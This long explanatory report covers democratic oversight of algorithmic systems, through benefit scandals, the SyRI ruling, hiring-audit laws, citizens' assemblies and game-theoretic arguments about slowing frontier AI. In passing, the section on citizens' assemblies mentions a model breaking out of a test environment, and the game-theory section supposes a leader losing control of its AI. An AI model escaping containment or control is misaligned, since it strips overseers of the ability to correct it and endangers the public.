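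Finally, the bank could look for mistakes without waiting for anyone to complain. If a tenth of all refusals are wrong, a random sample of 400 should contain about 40 errors. If half of those came from the same faulty payment records, the bank could correct the records and rescore everyone affected, which would reverse about 500 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, 20 times as many as the appeals did. Individuals cannot do this because each sees only one file. A bank that profits from cautious lending has little reason to do it unless someone outside the bank can demand the results.

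## Public oversight of algorithmic systems in government and at work

Democratic oversight of an algorithmic system in use means that elected bodies, courts, workers or residents can find out about it, question it, change it and stop it. Outsiders can demand an organisation's error rates only if they know which systems it uses and have some power over those systems. An internal audit may find the same faults, but the auditors report to the managers responsible for the system, who can ignore their findings.

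In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a weak and a strong form of democratic control over AI. The weak form covers only systems governments use. Citizens must know about them, the law must authorise them, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. The strong form also covers private companies and lets the public decide whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection. At present, specialists tend to settle such questions in standards bodies and professional groups that few of the people affected could join.

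### Two benefit scandals

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, covering up to 96% of the cost for low-income families, and later reclaims anything a family was not entitled to. In 2013 it began using a self-learning program to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and those without it got higher risk scores.

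According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority suspended childcare benefit payments to parents with high risk scores and passed their files to an official, who could not see why the program had picked them. A missing signature could be enough for the authority to demand back everything it had paid. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments. The anti-fraud work also had to recover enough money to pay for itself, which gave officials a reason to pursue people whether or not they were guilty.

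By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). It had awarded them an average of about €40,400, or nearly €1.8 billion in total, not counting debt relief and other help. Amnesty does not blame the program for all of this harm. The rules were harsh on anyone under investigation, regardless of how officials had selected them.

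Several institutions noticed the problem early. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017 but could only make recommendations. The highest administrative court could have stopped the all-or-nothing repayments but upheld them until October 2019. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, as did journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

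Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used much simpler software. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the government took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match the reports. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income:

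(13 × 2,000) ÷ 26 = $1,000

The software would conclude that she had hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits.

Estimates of Robodebt's damage differ because they count different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

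Robodebt continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal could cancel an individual's debt, but the government kept using the same method for everyone else. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared a debt based on it unlawful. A settlement worth $1.2 billion followed in 2020. The royal commission that established how officials had ignored legal advice reported in 2023, nearly four years after the scheme ended.

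### The ruling against SyRI

Without waiting for a scandal, a group of civil rights organisations, two authors and a trade union federation challenged the law that authorised SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud.

SyRI combined records from several agencies, such as those on work, tax, housing and benefits. It gave a person points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts examined the file and could recommend an investigation. The government published neither the indicators nor the method, and did not tell people when it had reported them as a risk. It used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

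In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law violated the right to private life because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and they did not object to risk profiles as such. But they could not check whether the indicators were valid or whether the system was biased against poor people and immigrants. They also found it hard to imagine any personal data that the law would keep out of SyRI. The analysts' review did not satisfy the court, since nobody outside could see how the analysts made the final selection.

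The ruling left the government room to argue that fraudsters would exploit a published list of indicators, because the court would have considered whether other legal safeguards compensated for secrecy. The court noted that no independent party reviewed projects in advance, and that the committee advising on them represented agencies with an interest in catching fraud. An outside reviewer with access to the indicators and the power to refuse a project might have satisfied the judges.

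Parliament had passed the SyRI law, so approval by an elected body had not been enough to protect people. Profiling also continued after the judgment. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* found that the Dutch student finance agency had discriminated with a fraud-detection system it used from 2012 to 2023. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination, created after the childcare scandal, called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission has also developed a test agencies can use to check their own work for discrimination. Parliament passed a motion asking all public service providers to use it, but DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reports that the home affairs minister refused to make it compulsory.

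### How a fraud detector can be mostly right and mostly wrong

Even an unbiased fraud detector can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. A system that flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones would flag 800 guilty people and 4,950 innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
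| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the people flagged, the share who are innocent is:

4,950 ÷ 5,750 ≈ 86%

This happens because fraud has a low base rate, meaning that it is rare among claimants. Honest people outnumber fraudsters by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are fraudsters. The agency could still truthfully describe the system as about 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 people correctly.

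The most reliable way to reveal the problem is to make the agency publish how many people the system flagged and how many of them turned out to be at fault. Here 14% were at fault, and a legislator would need no technical training to ask about the other 86%. A bare entry in a public register would not reveal the problem, and an impact assessment written before launch would do so only if the agency had run a pilot. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot had shown that barely half of its matches were right, which should have been enough to stop HMRC from suspending payments before it had checked the matches.

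The agency cannot find the 200 fraudsters the system missed by investigating only flagged people. To estimate that number, it would also have to investigate a random sample of people it had not flagged. In a sample of 1,000, it should find about two fraudsters.

The system is still useful, because checking claimants at random would find fraud in only 1% of cases and the system does 14 times better. An agency could sensibly use it to choose which claimants to phone with a few questions, but it would be a terrible way to decide whose payments to stop. Overseers therefore need to know what an agency does to the people its software flags, as well as how accurate the software is.

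### Registers and impact assessments

Amsterdam and Helsinki have published algorithm registers since 2020. Each entry describes a system's purpose, its data and the role of officials, and gives a contact for questions. An accurate entry for the Dutch childcare program would have listed citizenship among its inputs, and a lawyer who read it could have challenged the program years earlier. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that such disclosures are often too many and too complex for ordinary citizens, so registers depend on campaigners and other civil society groups to use them.

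Registers are often incomplete. British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. New York City still has no full inventory of its AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report their own systems and carries out some risk assessments only when agencies volunteer. It says its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate tools and take complaints from the public, was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further.

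Canada has the best-known system of public-sector impact assessments. Since 2020 its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions about people. Some answers add risk points, for instance if the decision is hard to reverse or the software uses sensitive data. The total places the system on one of four levels, which determines the safeguards. Experts must review systems at level II and above, a human must make the final decision at level III and above, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The department must publish the completed assessment.

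Departments also earn points for precautions such as consulting people and testing for bias. If they earn at least 80% of the points available, they can deduct 15% from their risk score. A system with 58% of the possible risk points belongs on level III, which runs from 51% to 75%. With the deduction, its score is:

58 × 0.85 ≈ 49%

That puts it on level II, where software may decide without a human. Good precautions reduce risk, but the department scores its own answers, so completing the form well can help it remove the human from the decision. The public can read the result but has no vote on it.

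In November 2025 Canada published a register of more than 400 federal AI systems, but departments had published only a few dozen impact assessments by then. Many of the 400 probably make no decisions about individuals and need no assessment, but an outsider cannot easily tell which. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply in December 2027, public bodies will have to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights and register its use in an EU database. The public will not be able to see entries on policing and migration.

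### Council votes, contracts and bans

About two dozen American cities and counties require a council vote before the police can acquire surveillance technology. The police first write a report on what the technology does, what it costs and whom it could harm, and propose a policy for using it. Residents can comment at a public hearing before the council approves, amends or rejects the proposal. If the technology is approved, the police report every year on how they have used it. In some cities, including Oakland and San Diego, a board of residents and specialists advises the council.

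Outright refusals appear to be uncommon, though nobody seems to keep a national count. San Diego's council approved a network of street cameras and number-plate readers in 2023 against the recommendation of its privacy board. A few months later it narrowed its surveillance law, because departments had listed hundreds of technologies that needed review, many of them mundane. Counting only refusals understates a council's influence, since the police may drop a weak proposal or tighten a policy before the vote. Councils have also become more willing to refuse. In 2025 several cities ended contracts for number-plate cameras after reports that police elsewhere had searched the data on behalf of immigration authorities.

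An executive can get round a council's refusal, as Denver's mayor did that year. In May the council unanimously rejected a $666,000 contract extension with Flock Safety, a company that supplies such cameras. In October the mayor extended the arrangement at no cost to the city, so the extension did not need the council's approval. A rule that covers the use of a technology, whether or not the city pays for it, would close that gap.

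Contracts can give a public agency powers that the law does not. Before buying a system, the agency can insist on the right to see test results, inspect the software, keep its own records of decisions and leave without penalty if the system proves discriminatory. Amsterdam wrote standard terms of this kind, which became a basis for model clauses that the EU offers to other public buyers. The agency must secure these terms before signing, because it has little leverage once it depends on the supplier. Residents still rely on the agency to use these powers.

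A ban avoids the need to judge each purchase. San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and the EU's AI Act has prohibited practices such as social scoring since February 2025. Bans are simple to understand but still need enforcement. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed its use for serious crimes under certain conditions. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the city's police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, which those conditions did not permit. Voters can also choose to weaken public oversight, as San Franciscans did in 2024 when they approved a measure that lets the police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

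### Workers' power over software

Employees often know more than customers or claimants about the software that affects them, because they deal with it every day. German law gives them unusual power over it. Staff in a workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can delay a system and change its terms, but it may not be able to block it permanently. Since 2021 the council has also had a clear right to consult an AI expert at the employer's expense.

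The power of works councils has limits. Fewer than a tenth of eligible workplaces have one, although these tend to be the larger workplaces. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court held that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the works council's consent, because the company could not see what they typed.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Platforms must tell workers, their representatives and, on request, the authorities how their software monitors people and makes decisions. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and workers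 can ask for a human to review other important decisions.

At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its software affects working conditions and equal treatment, and it must involve workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it where necessary. Representatives can consult an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. These duties are stronger than a register because they connect what workers learn to a requirement to act. But the platform still carries out the evaluation, and couriers who rarely meet may have no representatives.

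Unions have already won such a case without the directive. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. Riders who missed a booked shift lost priority for future ones, even if they were ill or on strike. Deliveroo had stopped using the system by then, but the court ordered it to pay the unions €50,000.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023, relies on public disclosure. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

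The auditor calculates how often each sex and ethnic group passes the tool's screening, then divides that rate by the rate for the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass, the impact ratio for women is:

0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would comply, though it could face a claim under other laws.

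*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool does not count, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

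Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That may mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results had good reason to decide the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same address. Many audits left out applicants whose sex or ethnicity was unknown, and this can change the result. In the example above, suppose another 20 women did not state their sex and none of them passed. The true ratio would be:

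(42 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations, so enforcement may improve. A separate city law passed in 2026 requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

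Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that since January Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees. The state has postponed the detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices, but lets courts consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. The Illinois approach avoids a weakness of Local Law 144, which lets an employer comply merely by publishing a bad audit result. But someone still has to discover the discrimination, which is harder without published audits.

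### Objections to public oversight

Public oversight of software can take years or only days. Critics argue that it is too slow, and in the Netherlands seven years passed between the launch of the risk program and the inquiry's report. England had a much faster case in August 2020, after the pandemic had forced the British government to cancel exams. The exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered nearly 40% of them. Students got their results on 13 August and protested in the streets, and the government abandoned the algorithm on 17 August.

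The students all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected, whereas benefit claimants get letters one at a time and many assume the mistake is their own. Publishing outcomes would reveal faults in benefit systems sooner. Requiring approval in advance takes time, as San Diego discovered, so it makes sense to reserve it for systems that can seriously harm people. Bogiatzis-Gibbons likewise accepts that democratic decisions are expensive and that many of the thousands of algorithms in use matter little.

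Critics also doubt that councillors, judges or workers understand the technology well enough. They can hear from experts, as assemblies chosen by lot do, though Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that they need competing experts to avoid capture by one group. Officials may also fail to use the expertise available to them. New York's enforcement department admitted having limited technical skills, yet Cunningham and Witt note that it did not consistently consult the city's own technology office. The judges in the SyRI case, however, did not need to understand the algorithm to recognise that the government had given them no means of checking it.

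The worry that oversight becomes paperwork has the most evidence behind it, including New York's missing audits and Canada's self-scored forms. An experiment in Amsterdam suggests how to avoid this. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers adjusted the training data. A council representing benefit recipients opposed the project anyway. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch applicants and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city ended the project.

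Smart Check cost about €500,000, roughly as much as the Dutch state has awarded to a dozen victims of the childcare scandal. The tests mattered because city politicians had to decide after the pilot whether to continue, and were willing to stop. But Amsterdam's officials chose to run the pilot and let journalists examine the model, and an agency with more to hide would do neither unless the law required it.

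## Citizens' assemblies and public input on AI

Amsterdam's politicians could end Smart Check because the city owned the model. Voters have no comparable control over frontier models. Governments sometimes delay a release, but the companies decide what to train, how a model should answer questions about abortion or suicide, and how fast to make it more capable.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But polls indicate only broadly what people want, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Someone who says AI should slow down hasn't said which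 research should stop, or whether they would still want a pause if China carried on. A citizens' assembly gives a small group the time and information to answer such questions on the public's behalf.

### From the lottery to the recommendation

Organisers start by inviting thousands of people at random. Those who volunteer enter a second lottery, which a computer adjusts so that those chosen resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. Suppose 10,000 people receive an invitation to an assembly of 100 and 400 accept, half of them graduates. If graduates make up 30% of the population, the computer draws 30 of the 200 graduates and 70 of the 200 others. This corrects the balance of education, but only 4% of those invited accepted, so people who trust the government or enjoy arguing about politics may still be over-represented.

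Members usually receive payment for their time. They question experts and campaigners who disagree with one another, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, then draft recommendations and vote on them. This often takes several weekends.

An assembly of 100 is too small to settle a close question reliably. If 55% of the population supports a pause, a random sample of 100 will contain fewer than 50 supporters about 13% of the time, even before anyone changes their mind. With 1,000 members, this would almost never happen.

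The recommendations of citizens' assemblies seldom have legal force. The sponsor can promise to reply to them, put them to a referendum or adopt them. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community must debate what its assemblies recommend and explain any refusal. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked roughly 160 residents, nearly all of them chosen by lot, whether to change its voting system, and promised a referendum on their proposal. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

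Citizens' assemblies suit some questions about AI better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could agree in advance on the limits officials must observe in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Both tasks depend on public values. Members would be much worse at working out why a model had broken out of a test environment, which requires specialist skill, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information.

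### The Democracy Levels

The Democracy Levels grade how much power a company hands over to an assembly, because a company can hold an impressive assembly and then ignore it. Ovadya and colleagues borrowed the idea from the levels used for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine. The table uses the example of a company that needs rules on how its chatbot may try to persuade people.

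| Level | How the company makes the rules |
|---|---|
| L0 | It writes them alone |
| L1 | It consults the public, then interprets the answers as it likes |
| L2 | The public process produces usable rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The public's rules bind the company, as long as they are lawful and feasible |
| L4 | A set event, such as the launch of a new model, automatically starts a binding process |
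| L5 | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A higher level is not always better, because a binding decision by a badly informed group could do more harm than ignored advice from a good one. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, for instance by asking whether participants were representative and well informed. They place the work of Meta's Oversight Board on user appeals at L4 because it regularly makes binding decisions on individual posts, but its members do not represent the public. The board's advice on wider policy reaches only L1.

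They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, the outsiders cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify doing so. The pace of frontier development meets all three conditions, while a chatbot's default tone meets hardly any, since a user who dislikes it can usually change it.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta consult the public

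In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, what rules a chatbot should follow. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles known as a constitution. The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's statements but not reply to them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

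The researchers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Polis identifies groups of people who vote alike, and its scoring favours statements that every group supports. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and another 20%. The first statement below has more support overall, but the second has the higher score across groups:

| Support in large group | Support in small group | Overall support | Score across groups |
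|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Anthropic's staff merged similar statements, reworded them as principles and trained a small model on the result. They trained a second model on principles the company had written. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social characteristics in a standard test. This result counts against the fear that public input must make a model worse, though one small model proves little about frontier systems.

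Anthropic kept the final decision, so Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment at L1. The company later used one principle in training a model that it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the tens of millions of people who talk to the model.

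OpenAI began in 2023 with a grant programme that paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it never came close to matching the company's reach. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a more direct exercise, called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It drafted changes based on the disagreements, adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others, such as letting its models write political content tailored to particular groups. This was still L1 because OpenAI chose which changes to make, but outsiders could at least see some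 of the changes it had rejected.

Meta has held larger discussions. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to consider harassment in the company's virtual reality platform. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss generative AI, including how long chatbots should keep data. Unlike the users of Polis, these participants could hear one another's arguments. The forums informed Meta's decisions but did not bind the company, so they are also L1.

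The largest exercise took place over one week in 2025, when Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. It was also the least like an assembly, because participants didn't hear each other's views, people who avoid Claude had no say, and Anthropic decided what to do with the answers.

### Taiwan's assembly and the campaign for a global one

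In 2024 Taiwan used an assembly to deal with fraudulent advertisements, many of which featured deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. According to Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. It then chose a representative group of 447 people and divided them into 44 online groups of about ten. Software showed each group a transcript, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could accept it.

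According to Tang, more than 85% of the members were happy with the final package and the rest could accept it. Taiwan regulated the advertisements by law two months later, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, according to official figures. The government and legislature made the final decisions, so this was also L1 on the Democracy Levels, though the public had far more influence than in most company exercises.

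The fall in scams suggests that the law worked, but officials might have written a similar law without an assembly. The assembly more clearly showed that people in a country wary of censorship would accept new rules for online platforms. Scam advertisements are also an easy case, since hardly anyone defends them. The rule that everyone must be able to live with a proposal keeps drastic ideas from leaving the small groups, a serious drawback if a danger required drastic action.

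International efforts are at an earlier stage. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI during its EU presidency in 2024, but EU institutions had no duty to follow their advice. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants local assemblies and global deliberation to inform international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is one of two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). By September the campaign was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

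Organisers can build on citizens' assemblies that already exist or are being set up. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggested paying existing assemblies to consider AI. For instance, a standing assembly on climate change could examine AI's environmental impact. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a global assembly that was already being set up, with climate as its first subject.

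### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly to help slow frontier AI development. They assume two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use fear of China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

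Their second premise is that both races resemble a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters would prefer the stag, so they settle for a hare only when they stop trusting the others. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one country or company gains by racing on alone.

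Here are possible payoffs for two countries, with the first number in each cell going to the United States:

| Stag hunt | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States does better by slowing too, because 4 is more than 3. If China races, the United States should race, because 2 is more than 0. Suppose it thinks China will slow with probability p. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. It should slow if:

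4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3

The outcome therefore depends on trust, hence Landemore and Tang's third premise that the players need assurance rather than a world government to coerce them. With more players, they need a great deal of assurance. If slowing down is worthwhile only when all five companies do it, and each is 90% sure that any given rival will comply, its confidence that all four will comply is only 0.9^4 ≈ 66%.

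Raising the value of racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the first table into a prisoner's dilemma, where assurance alone does not help.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each now do better by racing, whatever the other does. If the United States had proof that China had slowed down, it would only conclude that it could take the lead.

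Which table is closer to the truth depends largely on how dangerous it is to race alone. Suppose a lone leader gets 6 if all goes well and 0 if it loses control of its AI. If it puts the chance of disaster at one half, racing alone is worth 3 and it is in a stag hunt. If it puts the chance at one sixth, racing alone is worth 5 and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The dividing line is one third:

6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4

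Two governments can therefore look at the same technology and believe they are playing different games. Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which fits the prisoner's dilemma better. The company heads who called for a slower pace that month spoke as if they were in a stag hunt, although in either game a player can call for cooperation without intending to cooperate. Landemore and Tang's second premise is plausible for leaders who think disaster is likely, but nobody has shown that the leaders in Washington and Beijing think so.

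The case for verification does not depend on that premise, because the governments make this choice repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats gains 1 point a month until its rival notices. Once both are racing, it loses 2 points a month compared with mutual restraint. If inspectors detect cheating quickly, the cheater ends up worse off, unless a lead of a few months is enough to win for good.

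Landemore and Tang's final premise is that verification also needs a witness all sides believe. They argue that outside evaluators cannot reassure a rival government while companies hire the evaluators and set the thresholds they test against. Austin has a similar objection to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate tests and incident reports. The companies would pay for it, and no public regulator would supervise it. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of both companies and governments.

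A citizens' assembly would be poorly placed to verify an AI slowdown, because members chosen by lot cannot inspect a data centre and would have to rely on experts. Chinese officials deciding whether to trust an American slowdown would probably care more about whether their own inspectors had counted the chips. Members from authoritarian countries might also be unable to speak freely. An assembly would be better at deciding how much risk is acceptable, since that is a question of values, and inspectors from rival countries could then check compliance. Its decisions might also make it politically harder for an elected government to race.

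A global assembly would take years to organise, so Landemore has proposed reaching it in three steps. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft constitution within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a UN-convened global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

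The first step would be fast, but the models that summarised the answers would have a great deal of influence. Landemore cites an investigation in which The Economist compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy.

She expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint research or chips. But the United States has a large influence over who gets advanced chips, so the threat would do little if it refused.

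### How the voting rule changes the result

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use it to identify where the public could influence a model. People could vote on whether to build a system for a particular use, which data to train it on, how to settle disagreements between data labellers, what goal to train it towards, which values to teach it and what standard it must meet before release. Collective Constitutional AI used public input only for the values.

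The voting rule can matter as much as the votes. Suppose an assembly of 100 must decide whether to release a new model now, delay it or cancel it:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Release | Delay | Cancel |
| 35 | Cancel | Delay | Release |
| 25 | Delay | Cancel | Release |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the company releases the model. If the assembly eliminates Delay, which has the fewest first choices, and holds a run-off, Cancel beats Release by 60 to 40. If it compares the options in pairs, Delay wins, beating Release by 60 to 40 and Cancel by 65 to 35. The same preferences among 100 people can therefore lead to release, cancellation or delay, depending on the voting rule.

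Members can also get a better result from the run-off by not voting. If 16 of the 40 members who want a release don't vote, Release has only 24 first choices and is eliminated first. Delay then beats Cancel by 49 to 35, so the absent members get their second choice instead of their last. Bachmann and colleagues want AI systems that accept public input to meet a "participation" condition, under which taking part must never leave someone worse off. They suggest testing how often a system breaks such conditions, since nobody can expect a complex model to satisfy them every time.

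The right rule for combining people's views depends on the decision. When people must choose a number, Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median, the middle value. Suppose five groups say that a model may give harmful answers to at most 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12% of test questions. The average is 4% and the median is 2%. If the most permissive group exaggerates and says 32%, the average doubles to 8% but the median stays at 2%.

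The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Voting is still worthwhile, but organisers should choose and publish the voting rule before they know how people will vote, so that they can't pick a rule that gives the result they want.

### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), opposes giving the public a larger direct role in AI decisions. He argues that wider participation would duplicate institutions that are already democratic, use resources in ways that create new injustices, and have moral blind spots of its own. He also thinks many decisions about AI can be legitimate without this kind of democratic approval. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public policy more democratic.

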